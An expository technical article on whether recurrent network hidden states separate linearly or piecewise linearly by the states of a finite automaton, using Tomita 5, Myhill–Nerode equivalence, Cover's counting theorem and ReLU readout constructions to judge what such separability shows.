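# Piecewise linear separability of neural network hidden states, and what it shows about discrete states

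## Automata, recurrent networks and hidden states

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and passes a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from step to step. A finite automaton reads the same sequence while moving among a small, fixed number of discrete states. Researchers can run both on a task that both can do, such as deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s obeys some rule, and compare the network's vector with the automaton's state at every step. They have often found that flat boundaries divide the space of vectors into regions, each containing only vectors that occur while the automaton is in one particular state. Hidden states with this property are called piecewise linearly separable.

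Such a network may contain an internal version of the automaton, but this is not certain. The question matters to anyone who hopes to check or explain a network by replacing it with a small machine that can be inspected. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) measured the piecewise linear separability of hidden states in 1,350 trained networks, with the ultimate goal of verifying such networks.

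### Finite automata and the Tomita 5 language

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA, or simply "automaton") is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states, Σ is a finite alphabet of input symbols, q₀ is the start state, and F is the set of accepting states. The transition function δ takes a state and a symbol and gives the next state. To process a string, the automaton starts in q₀ and applies δ once for each symbol in order. It accepts the string if it ends in a state in F and rejects it otherwise.

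An automaton's language is the set of strings it accepts, and a language is regular if some automaton recognises it. Intuitively, a machine can recognise a regular language with memory that does not grow with the length of the string (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022, *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*).

The running example is Tomita 5, the language of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of each. It includes the empty string, since zero is even, and 0110, but not 011. It is the fifth of seven regular languages over a two-symbol alphabet that Masaru Tomita picked in 1982 to test a program that searched for automata. The seven became the standard benchmark for work on automata and recurrent networks, and *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) still used them.

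An automaton for Tomita 5 only has to track the parities of the 0s and 1s, not their counts, so four states are enough. In the names below, the first letter is the parity of the 0s (E for even, O for odd) and the second is the parity of the 1s.

| State | 0s so far | 1s so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EE (start) | even | even | OE | EO | yes |
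| OE | odd | even | EE | OO | no |
| EO | even | odd | OO | EE | no |
| OO | odd | odd | EO | OE | no |

Older papers word the rule differently. Watrous and Kuhn's 1991 conference paper, *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, lists it as a rule about "bit pairs", under which the number of 01s plus the number of 10s must be even. This defines the same language if the string is split into consecutive pairs. A pair 00 or 11 leaves the parities of the number of 0s and the number of 1s unchanged, while 01 or 10 flips both, so both numbers end up even exactly when the number of mixed pairs is even. Counting every place where a 0 and a 1 are neighbours gives a different language. Watrous and Kuhn's tally of 683 accepted strings out of the 2,047 of length ten or less fits the even/even definition.

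### When two histories count as the same state

The number of states an automaton needs, four in this case, depends on what can still happen after each input. Two possible input histories, the strings u and v, are equivalent for a language if, for every string w, either uw and vw both belong to the language or neither does. This is called Myhill–Nerode equivalence, after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who worked out the theory in the late 1950s. Their theorem is that a language is regular exactly when all possible histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language.

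In Tomita 5, the histories 0 and 110 are equivalent because each has an odd number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so any continuation gives the same answer for both. The histories 0 and 1 are not equivalent, even though the automaton rejects both. Adding a 0 to each gives 00, which is in the language, and 10, which is not. Two histories can therefore have the same answer now and still be different states, because a state is defined by the answers for all possible continuations.

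The same test shows that none of the four states is redundant. The empty continuation separates EE from the rest, since only EE accepts. Adding a 0 separates OE from both EO and OO, and adding a 1 separates EO from OO.

An automaton with no redundant states is the minimal automaton of its language, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. Larger automata for the same language always exist. A machine that tracked the two parities and also recorded the last symbol it read would accept exactly the strings of Tomita 5 with about twice as many states. Some of those states would differ only in the symbols that led to them, and a standard minimisation procedure would merge them. Muškardin and colleagues describe every pair of states in the minimal automaton as "distinguishable through future behavior". The distinction between minimal and larger automata matters for networks because a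 network may well keep information about its past that the task doesn't require.

Some languages have no finite automaton. One example is the set of strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The histories 0, 00, 000 and so on all fall into different classes, since each needs a different number of 1s to complete it. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and no finite set of states is enough.

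### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network has the same outline as an automaton, with vectors where the automaton has states. It consists of an update function r and an output function o. At step t the network combines the previous hidden state with the current input, and computes an answer from the result:

hₜ = r(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),  yₜ = o(hₜ).

Here hₜ is a vector of d real numbers, and xₜ encodes the current symbol, usually as a list of zeros with a single one in the position for that symbol. The update r corresponds to δ, the initial vector h₀ to q₀, and the output o to F. An automaton for Tomita 5 passes one of four labels from each step to the next, while the network passes a hidden state that can be any point in a d-dimensional space. The equations don't limit the network to a few points or make it return to a point it has already visited.

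Three types of network appear often in this literature, and they differ in the form of r. An Elman network multiplies the previous hidden state and the input by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate, most often tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second vector, the cell state, alongside the hidden state, and learned gates that control what enters the cell, what stays and what leaves. Muškardin and colleagues join the two vectors end to end and treat the result as the hidden state, since both influence the next step. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) also has gates but only one vector.

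Merrill and Tsilivis point out that Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky formalised automata in 1956 partly as a discrete model of neural networks. The course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) include a 1967 theorem of Minsky's which, in modern terms, says that a simple recurrent network with a linear output layer can recognise any regular language, meaning any language that a finite automaton can recognise. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open which solution training will find.

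### Labelled hidden states

To compare a trained network with an automaton, one needs to know which state the automaton is in when the network has a given hidden state. The method is simple. Take a set of strings the network can process. For each string, set the network to h₀ and the automaton to q₀, and store the pair (h₀, q₀). Then feed both of them the next symbol, store the new pair, and carry on to the end of the string. The string 0110 gives five pairs for Tomita 5:

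| Step | Symbol read | String so far | Hidden state stored | Automaton state stored | In the language? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | (empty) | h₀ | EE | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | h₁ = r(h₀, 0) | OE | no |
| 2 | 1 | 01 | h₂ = r(h₁, 1) | OO | no |
| 3 | 1 | 011 | h₃ = r(h₂, 1) | OE | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0110 | h₄ = r(h₃, 0) | EE | yes |

The vectors h₁ and h₃ have the same label, OE, but the network computed them from different inputs, and they may be close together or far apart. The vectors h₁ and h₂ have different labels, although the correct answer at both steps is "no". This string never reaches the state EO, so one string is not enough. Muškardin and colleagues ran 2,000 strings through each network and collected roughly 10,000 different vectors.

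These experiments never use the automaton's states as training targets. Merrill and Tsilivis, for instance, trained their network on whether each prefix of a string was in the language, so for Tomita 5 the label would be "no" in states OE, EO and OO. If the network's hidden states still separate those three, the separation did not come from the training labels.

However, one can label the hidden states of any network, including one that has not learned the language. Watrous and Kuhn trained five networks with eleven state units each on Tomita's own examples for language 5, about twenty strings. All five reached a low error on those examples, yet the best of them correctly classified only 63% of the strings up to length ten. The labelling procedure would still run on these networks, but the labels would track an automaton whose rule the networks were not following. Any report that hidden states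 separate should therefore also give the network's accuracy. More training data largely removes the problem. Merrill and Tsilivis used 100,000 training strings of length 100, and their networks reached perfect accuracy on longer test strings for all seven Tomita languages.

### Where the question came from

The idea that hidden vectors might match automaton states dates from the late 1980s. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained an Elman network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar devised by the psychologist Arthur Reber. Each letter occurs at two places in the grammar, with different successors, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters may follow. After 60,000 training strings, the network accepted every grammatical string in a test set of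 70,000 random strings and rejected all the others. When the researchers grouped the hidden vectors from a small set of strings by similarity, the groups matched the states of the grammar's automaton, regardless of which letter the network had just read.

In the same paper, however, Cleeremans and colleagues reported that the vectors within each group fell into subgroups according to the path that had led to the node, information that an automaton discards. They also found that a network with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests without its vectors forming groups that clearly matched the nodes. They concluded that the match appears only when "resources are severely constrained". Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland gave a longer account in *Graded State Machines* (1991).

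C. Lee Giles's group came to the question through languages like Tomita 5. *Higher Order Recurrent Networks and Grammatical Inference*, a 1989 conference paper by Giles, Sun and colleagues, used a "dual parity" language that is Tomita 5 under another name. Their second-order networks had three to five state units, and each weight multiplied the product of one hidden unit and one input unit. The hidden vectors clustered around three values plus the initial state. Treating these as four states and minimising the result gave the four-state automaton in the table above. Other random starting weights led to diagrams with more states, and the researchers warned that extraction might be difficult for more complicated grammars.

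Two years later, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues stated the general hypothesis that during training a network begins to divide its state space into "fairly well-separated, distinct regions or clusters" that represent the states of some automaton. They tested it on a random ten-state grammar that they had not looked at beforehand, and the automaton they extracted from the trained networks was correct. Giles, Miller and colleagues followed this with a journal paper, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). Omlin and Giles's *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) described this paper as extending the work of Cleeremans and colleagues from groups of vectors to complete automata.

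In the 1991 result, the networks misclassified a small share of strings up to length fifteen, usually under 1%, while the automaton extracted from them made no errors. The researchers reasonably counted this in favour of extraction, since they wanted the grammar. But the automaton cannot be an exact description of the network, because the two classify some strings differently.

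## What linear and piecewise linear separability mean

The "distinct regions" that Giles, Miller and colleagues described in 1991 could have had any shape. If a single flat boundary must separate each pair of states, almost no labelling of a large sample meets the requirement, whereas every labelling does if a region can be made up of multiple flat-sided pieces. Researchers have used "piecewise linear" for both conditions.

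### One hyperplane between two sets

Two finite sets of vectors in d-dimensional space, such as the hidden states stored with the label EE and those stored with OE, are linearly separable if some fixed vector w and number b make w·h + b positive for every vector h in one set and negative for every vector h in the other. Here w·h is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a hyperplane between the two sets, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in d dimensions.

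Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common, so separability can be tested without finding a hyperplane. The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points.

If w·h + b is positive throughout the first set and negative throughout the second, it is also positive at every weighted average of the first and negative at every weighted average of the second, so no point can be an average of both. Conversely, suppose the hulls do not meet. Then there is a shortest segment from one hull to the other, and the hyperplane that bisects this segment at a right angle separates the sets. If some point of a hull lay on or beyond that hyperplane, sliding the segment's end in that hull slightly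 towards the point would shorten the segment. The end would stay inside the hull, so the original segment could not have been the shortest.

*On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (Corrêa, Delle Donne and Marenco, 2017) derives the same equivalence from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. Either a hyperplane separates the two sets, or some weighted average of the points in one set equals a weighted average of the points in the other. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find the hyperplane or the weights, whichever exists, so the answer can always be checked.

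Two sets of hidden states are linearly separable if a hyperplane divides them, even when the nearest state is only a billionth of a unit from it. The distance from the hyperplane to the nearest state is called the margin, and it must be reported separately.

### Many states and the highest score

An automaton usually has more than two states. A linear readout gives each automaton state q a score, g_q(h) = w_q·h + b_q, and assigns the hidden state h to the automaton state with the highest score. Duda, Hart and Stork call this a "linear machine" in their textbook chapter *Linear Discriminant Functions*. The automaton states are linearly separable on a sample if some linear readout assigns every hidden state in the sample to the correct automaton state.

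The shape of the regions follows from the definition. State q outscores state r wherever

(w_q − w_r)·h + (b_q − b_r) > 0,

which is everything on one side of a hyperplane. The region for q is the part of the space where this holds for every other state r at once, so it is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Such an intersection is a convex polyhedron, possibly one that stretches to infinity: it has flat sides, and the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Where two regions touch, their common border lies in the hyperplane on which the two scores are equal. The joint boundary is therefore piecewise linear, although every score is linear. With m states there are m(m − 1)/2 such hyperplanes, or six for the four states of Tomita 5, and some of them may play no part because the two regions never touch.

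A readout of this kind can classify every state correctly even when no single linear boundary separates one of the states from the rest. Suppose three hidden states, labelled L, M and R, lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. The scores −x for L, ½ for M and x for R classify all three correctly, with boundaries at −½ and ½. But no single boundary point separates 0 from both −1 and 1, because 0 lies between them. An experimenter who trained a linear detector for each state to distinguish it from the other two would conclude that M was not linearly separable.

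The one-against-the-rest test is thus stricter than the highest-score test. When every state passes it, the highest-score test succeeds too, because the detectors' values can serve as scores, with the right detector positive and all the others negative. Testing the states two at a time is too lenient, because every pair can be separable even when no linear readout classifies all the states correctly. For example, three rays could leave a point O at equal angles, with one hidden state near O on each ray and another further out. The labels, near then far, are A and B on the first ray, B and C on the second, and C and A on the third. A line separates any two of the labels. If a linear readout classified all six points correctly, A's score minus B's would be positive at the near point on the first ray and negative at the far one. This difference changes at a constant rate along a straight line,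 so it would also be positive at O. By the same argument, B would outscore C at O, and C would outscore A, which is impossible.

One can test many states properly by turning the problem into a two-class problem. The chapter describes one way to do this, Kesler's construction, which joins the weights for all the states into one long vector. Each hidden state then gives one linear inequality for each wrong state, requiring the correct state to score higher. A linear program can decide whether any set of weights satisfies all the inequalities.

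### States with several regions

Piecewise linear separability is more general because it allows a state to have more than one polyhedron. The standard example is XOR, the "exclusive or" function. Its four points are the corners of a square, with one label for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and another for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The centre of the square is the midpoint of both pairs, so the convex hulls intersect and no linear readout can classify all four points correctly. The parallel lines x + y = ½ and x + y = 1½ do separate the labels. The strip between them contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), while (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie in two separate regions on either side, which share a label.

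The textbook's "piecewise linear machine" makes this precise by giving each state several linear scores and choosing the state with the highest score. Equivalently, one can divide each state into substates, fit a linear readout to the substates, and then merge them back into the original states. For XOR, let s = x + y and use the three scores 0, s − ½ and 2s − 2. The first is highest at s = 0, the second at s = 1 and the third at s = 2, so the first and third belong to one label and the second to the other. The same method computes the parity of n bits with n + 1 scores. Corrêa and colleagues define the general sense for two classes directly on the sample. The classes are piecewise linearly separable if each can be split into groups so that some hyperplane separates each pair of groups from opposite classes.

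Whether hidden states are linearly separable depends on the labels as well as the vectors. Suppose a network for Tomita 5 kept its hidden states at the corners of a square, with one coordinate for the parity of the 0s and one for the parity of the 1s. A linear readout could then identify all four states. It could not separate even-length strings from odd-length ones, because the two even-length states, EE and OO, are at opposite corners. A linear readout that can identify every state may therefore still fail when some of those states are merged into one class.

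### Any labelling passes the general test

The general sense has a serious defect: it holds for any finite sample in which no vector has two different labels. To prove it, give each sampled vector c its nearest-neighbour cell, the set of points that are closer to c than to any other sampled vector. The squared distance from h to c is

|h|² − 2c·h + |c|².

The term |h|² is the same for every c, so the nearest sampled vector is the one with the highest linear score c·h − |c|²/2. Each cell is therefore the region where one score in a linear readout is highest. This region is a convex polyhedron and contains the cell's own vector. Joining all the cells with the same label gives each state a region made of finitely many polyhedra, which contains every sampled vector of that state.

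Only the walls between cells with different labels remain as boundaries, as *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (2021) describes for two classes. The proof does not use the network, the automaton or any relation between them, so the construction would still separate 10,000 hidden states perfectly if we shuffled their labels at random.

So a report that states are piecewise linearly separable in the general sense is uninformative without a further figure, such as the number of pieces. Two regions for one label and one for the other describe XOR compactly, but 10,000 cells for 10,000 vectors only restate the sample. *Max-min separability* presents an algorithm that adds hyperplanes one at a time until it has separated two sets to within a tolerance. Its success is expected with enough hyperplanes, so the informative result is how many it needed. Finding the smallest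 number is hard in general. Linear programming can determine whether one hyperplane is enough, but deciding whether two are enough is already NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

Counting pieces by the number of stored points can also understate how complex a boundary is. *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* (2019) proves that a nearest-neighbour rule with N + 1 labelled points can reproduce any convex polytope with N faces. The construction places one point inside the polytope and its mirror image across each face.

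Alternatively, one can report the margin. The nearest-neighbour construction does not control it, and it equals half the distance between the two closest vectors with different labels, however small that is. One can also test the readout on hidden states it was not fitted to, where a nearest-neighbour readout fitted to shuffled labels would do no better than chance. These hidden states must not include copies of the fitted vectors. Using different strings does not guarantee this, because a network computes the same vectors for two strings until the strings first differ.

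### Which readouts draw which boundaries

Most of the readouts in use have piecewise linear boundaries in one sense or the other:

| Readout | How it chooses a state | Regions for each state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Highest linear score | One convex polyhedron |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Highest linear score, computed from the states' means and a shared covariance | One convex polyhedron |
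| k-means, one cluster per state | Nearest cluster centre | One convex polyhedron |
| k-means, several clusters per state | Nearest centre, then the state matched to it | Several convex polyhedra |
| Decision tree | A series of thresholds on single coordinates | Any number of boxes |
| ReLU network | Highest output of a piecewise linear function | Any number of polyhedra |
| Multi-surface method | A series of planes found by linear programming | Any number of polyhedra |

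Logistic regression turns its scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function, which Muškardin and colleagues mention as a difference from LDA. Its boundaries are still linear, because the state with the highest score also has the highest probability. The two methods differ in how they choose the weights. LDA would be optimal if the vectors of each state followed a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every state. It does not search for a separating boundary, so it can misclassify vectors in a sample that another linear readout classifies perfectly. A failure of LDA is therefore weak evidence against linear separability. Logistic regression is a better test, although an implementation that stops early or penalises large weights can also miss a solution with a very small margin.

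A standard decision tree compares one coordinate with one threshold at a time, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary with steps parallel to the axes. It may need many pieces to separate two states that a single hyperplane would separate, so the number of pieces depends on the kind of piece used.

Each unit in a ReLU network outputs the larger of zero and its input. The network's scores are linear on each of finitely many polyhedra, so its decision boundaries are made of flat pieces, but the region assigned to a class need not be convex or even connected. Bennett and Mangasarian note that the multi-surface method, an older, related approach, is equivalent to a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer and can be trained greedily with linear programming.

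Muškardin and colleagues, whose experiments brought the phrase "piecewise linear separability" into current use for hidden states, used LDA and logistic regression, so they mean the highest-score sense, with one convex region per state. One precedent for this usage is *Multicategory classification by support vector machines* (1999), in which Bredensteiner and Bennett built a "piecewise-linear" classifier for several classes with one linear program. Muškardin and colleagues also argue that k-means will generally not find accurate clusters where piecewise linear separation is impossible. This is right for one cluster per state, but it can fail with more. In XOR, four clusters, one at each corner, match the two labels perfectly, although no linear readout can.

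### Counting the labellings that a hyperplane can produce

The highest-score sense does exclude something, and a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 measures how much. Take N vectors in d dimensions and consider all 2^N ways of giving each one of two labels. Cover counted the labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce:

C(N, d) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

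The theorem requires the vectors to be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Beyond this requirement, their locations don't affect the result.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the proof by adding one vector at a time. Take a labelling of the first N vectors that some hyperplane produces. If such a hyperplane can be made to pass through the new vector, a slight tilt puts that vector on either side, and the labelling extends in two ways. If not, it extends in only one. The labellings that extend in two ways number C(N, d − 1), because forcing the hyperplane through a given vector removes one dimension of freedom. Hence

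C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and starting from the two labellings of a single vector it gives the sum above.

A hyperplane with an offset b need not pass through the origin. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 accounts for the offset, so the count uses d + 1 dimensions. For the four corners of a square, this gives C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The other two are XOR and its reverse.

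Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the fraction of labellings that are linearly separable. This fraction equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when N is no larger than d, and exactly ½ when N = 2d. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) defines capacity as the largest number of vectors at which at least half the labellings are separable, so the capacity is 2d. In high dimensions, the fraction falls sharply around this value. For d = 100, more than 99.99% of labellings are separable at 150 vectors, half are at 200, and fewer than 0.1% are at 250.

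In the experiments of Muškardin and colleagues, the samples had roughly N = 10,000 points and the larger layers roughly d = 100 dimensions. For these values, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10^240 separable labellings out of 2 × 10^3010, or one in about 10^2770. This is the chance of getting at most 99 heads in 9,999 coin tosses. Allowing an offset raises the fraction about a hundredfold, but it is still negligible. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for vectors in random directions. If we reverse every vector with a negative label, the labelling is separable only when all the resulting vectors lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. This becomes exponentially unlikely when the points far outnumber the dimensions.

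Random labels drawn from four states would also fail to be linearly separable, because a linear readout has to separate each pair of states with a hyperplane, and any two states would still have about 5,000 randomly labelled vectors in total. *On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification* (2015) uses the same pairwise hyperplanes to bound the number of labellings that a highest-score classifier can produce.

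### Why hidden states are a poor match for the theorem

The odds of one in 10^2770 that a linear readout makes no errors on 10,000 hidden states apply only if the labels are independent of the vectors. An automaton's labels are not, because the network computes the hidden state from the same string that determines the automaton's state. We should therefore expect some relation between the two states, though it may have little to do with the automaton's rule.

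Hidden states also tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 is a poor measure of the number of independent cases. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) extends Cover's count to pairs of vectors that must share a label. The capacity depends on the angle between the two vectors in a pair. If they are at right angles, it is about one pair per dimension, or two vectors per dimension, as in Cover's result. It rises to two pairs per dimension as the vectors become nearly identical, because each pair then behaves like a single vector. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) counts whole groups instead of single vectors and allows the groups to be correlated with one another.

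The effect can be extreme. Suppose the 10,000 hidden states fell into 50 very tight groups in 100 dimensions, with one label per group and the group centres in general position. A linear readout could then realise every possible assignment of automaton states to groups, so finding that it could realise the automaton's own assignment would be no evidence. We would instead need to explain why no group contained two different labels.

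Vectors that are not in general position have fewer separable labellings. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) bounds the number for such vectors using their rank r, which is the number of dimensions they span, and the largest number s such that any s of them are linearly independent. When r and s differ, the count lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). In the paper's smallest example, one of four vectors in three dimensions is the sum of two others. This lowers the count from 14 to 12, because if those two share a label, their sum must have it too.

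For data with several components, such as a collection of curved surfaces, Häberle and Bölcskei find that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If the hidden states of a 100-unit network all lay in general position within a ten-dimensional subspace, the capacity for hyperplanes through the origin would be 20 instead of 200, and randomly labeled states would be even less likely to be linearly separable than Cover's formula for d = 100 implies.

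Cover's theorem therefore rules out the explanation that a linear readout with 100 inputs is flexible enough to fit anything. It cannot give the probability that hidden states would separate by the automaton's labels without training. Estimating that probability requires a comparison that keeps the correlations, such as an untrained network that reads the same strings.

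## What solving the task already guarantees

If a network solves its task, its hidden states must be separable, because it could not give the right answers otherwise. This argument does not apply to random labels. For networks made of ReLU units, it also gives a piecewise linear readout without any fitting.

### Different states need different hidden states

Suppose a network classifies every string correctly, and two histories u and v lead to different states of the minimal automaton. By Myhill–Nerode equivalence, there is a suffix w for which uw and vw have different correct answers. The network's later computation depends only on its current hidden state and the remaining input, so if u and v produced the same hidden state, the network would give the same answer for uw and vw, and one of those answers would be wrong. The hidden states after u and v must therefore differ.

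This holds for Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and it guarantees general piecewise linear separability on any finite sample. No sampled vector can have two labels, so nearest-neighbour cells separate the states. But that construction uses one cell per vector and depends on the sample. For a ReLU network, a single readout with a fixed number of pieces works for every hidden state the network can reach.

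### Short suffixes are enough

The readout tests the hidden state with a finite list of suffixes, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) calls a characterisation set. The list contains the empty suffix. For any two states that differ in their future answers, it also contains a suffix that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other.

In a minimal automaton with n states, where n is at least 2, any two states give different answers on some suffix of at most n − 2 symbols. The proof follows Moore's algorithm for minimising automata, which *Minimization of Automata* (2010) describes as a stepwise refinement. At step k, two states are in the same group if they give the same answers on all suffixes of length at most k. At k = 0 there are two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Neither is empty, because an automaton that always gave the same answer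 would need only one state. Increasing k by one splits a group exactly when some symbol takes two of its members to different groups. If a step splits no group, no later step will, because the next step repeats the same comparison. Every step therefore adds at least one group until each state is alone, which takes at most n − 2 steps from the initial two groups.

Some automata need the full length. The minimal automaton for strings with at least nine 1s has ten states, and only a suffix with exactly eight 1s separates "no 1s so far" from "one 1 so far". *Minimization of Automata* calls such automata "slow". They are unusual. In the random automata of *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026), words of logarithmic length are enough to distinguish any two inequivalent states that the automaton keeps returning to.

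The list needs at most n − 1 suffixes. If we add a suffix only when it separates two states that the earlier suffixes left together, each addition creates at least one new group.

### A readout made from the network's own output

Take an Elman network with ReLU units and a linear output. It accepts the string read so far when the score

f(h) = c·h + e

is positive, where c is a vector of weights and e a number. If the network reads one more 0, its score will be

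f₀(h) = c·ReLU(Uh + v₀) + e,

where U holds the recurrent weights and v₀ combines the effect of the symbol 0 with the constant terms. A longer suffix adds one more ReLU step for each symbol. Once we fix the suffix, the score at its end is a function of the present hidden state alone.

That function is continuous and piecewise linear, like the scores of any ReLU network, because composing continuous piecewise linear functions gives another one (*Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2024). *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) applies this fact to the map from an intermediate layer to the output. A recurrent network reading a fixed suffix computes such a map, with one layer per symbol.

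If the network is correct, the sign of its score for each suffix in the characterisation set, meaning whether the score is positive, matches the automaton's answer from its current state. No two states have the same list of answers, so the signs identify the state. On any polyhedron where all the scores are linear, each sign condition selects a half-space, so each state has at most one convex region there. The state's full region is a union of finitely many convex polyhedra, which is what general piecewise linear separability requires.

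For Tomita 5, the bound allows suffixes of up to two symbols, but the empty suffix, 0 and 1 are enough:

| State | Sign now (empty suffix) | Sign after 0 | Sign after 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EE | + | − | − |
| OE | − | + | − |
| EO | − | − | + |
| OO | − | − | − |

The automaton accepts a given suffix only from the state whose parities match those of the suffix. Each suffix can therefore single out only one of the four states, so two suffixes would not be enough.

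Adding the suffix 01, which the automaton accepts only from OO, gives each state its own suffix. In a correct network, exactly one of the four scores is then positive, so the readout can choose the highest. A linear readout uses the same rule, but here only the score for EE has to be linear. The other three can change slope wherever a hidden unit switches on or off.

### When the output layer is already the boundary

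In any network with a linear output layer, including one with tanh units or gates, the score for the empty suffix is a linear function of the hidden state. If the network is correct, the output layer's hyperplane therefore separates accepting from rejecting states. The automaton for parity, which accepts strings with an even number of 1s, has only one accepting and one rejecting state, so this hyperplane separates all of its states. Finding a linear readout that perfectly separates the two states of a correct parity network therefore adds no evidence beyond the network's correct answers.

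A correct network's output layer must separate any two states whose outputs differ. In Tomita 5, it separates EE from the other three states, so only the separation of OE, EO and OO from one another can be informative. The output layer guarantees more when the task has more than two possible answers. Of the 59 languages that Muškardin and colleagues used, 24 came from randomly generated Moore machines, which are automata that give one of more than two possible outputs in each state.

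### What correct answers leave open

If a ReLU network solves the task correctly, general piecewise linear separability of its hidden states is no evidence beyond its behaviour. We would learn more from finding that each state occupies a single convex region, because correct answers do not guarantee that.

A network can classify every string correctly even though no linear readout can separate its discrete states, as a small example proves. In the example, the language consists of the four strings 010, 011, 100 and 101, the three-symbol strings whose first two symbols differ. A ReLU network can store the first two symbols as coordinates a and b. At the third step, two units compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), whose sum is 1 if the symbols differ and 0 if they are the same. Three more units count the steps and keep these two at zero at every other step, so seven units classify every string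 correctly. After two symbols, the hidden states lie at the corners of a square. The histories 01 and 10 share one discrete state, from which any single symbol leads to acceptance, and 00 and 11 share another, from which no continuation does. This is the XOR labeling of the corners, so no linear readout can separate the two states.

The number of pieces is also open. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) defines the pieces of a piecewise linear function as the maximal connected sets on which the function is linear plus a constant. For a suffix of one symbol, the score may bend at d hyperplanes, one for each hidden unit, and these can divide the d-dimensional space into as many as 2^d parts. For 100 units that is about 10^30 parts, far more than the 10,000 cells of a nearest-neighbour readout on a typical sample. Finding a readout that needs only a few pieces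 would therefore show something that solving the task does not guarantee.

Confident correct answers guarantee some distance between states, but correctness alone does not guarantee a margin of any particular size. Suppose that, after a distinguishing suffix, the network's scores for accepted and rejected strings always differ by at least γ, and that a change of one unit in the hidden state changes the score by at most L. Hidden states that the suffix distinguishes must then be at least γ/L apart. *Non-Commutative Lie-Algebraic State-Space Models* (Jia, 2026) gives a bound of this form for ReLU readouts. The bound can be weak for long suffixes, because L may grow with every symbol. If one step can double the distance between two hidden states, eight steps can multiply it by 256, which makes the guaranteed distance 256 times smaller. A margin is additional evidence only if it is clearly wider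 than the guaranteed distance.

### Where the guarantee stops

The argument assumes correct answers on every string, which no finite set of tests can establish for a network in general. Finite tests can be enough for automata. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, recall that two automata with n and m states that recognise different languages must disagree on some string of length at most n + m − 2. Testing all strings of up to m + 2 symbols is therefore enough to compare the four-state automaton for Tomita 5 with another automaton of m states. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a recurrent network is more like an infinite automaton, so m may not be finite. Even if the network's state is stored as 100 numbers of 32 bits, which makes m finite, m could be as large as 2^3200.

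Analysing a network's weights instead of testing it does not always reveal whether it matches a given automaton. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU units and a sigmoid output, whether the network accepts at least one string. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a network matches a given automaton could decide this by comparing the network with an automaton that rejects every string.

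But for the readout to be correct on every hidden state in a particular sample, it is enough that the network answers correctly after each sampled history followed by each suffix on the list. For 10,000 histories and the three suffixes of Tomita 5, that means checking 30,000 answers. The guarantee weakens gradually as accuracy falls. If the network is wrong on 1% of the histories after each suffix, at least one sign is wrong for at most 3% of the histories, so the readout still identifies the state for at least 97%.

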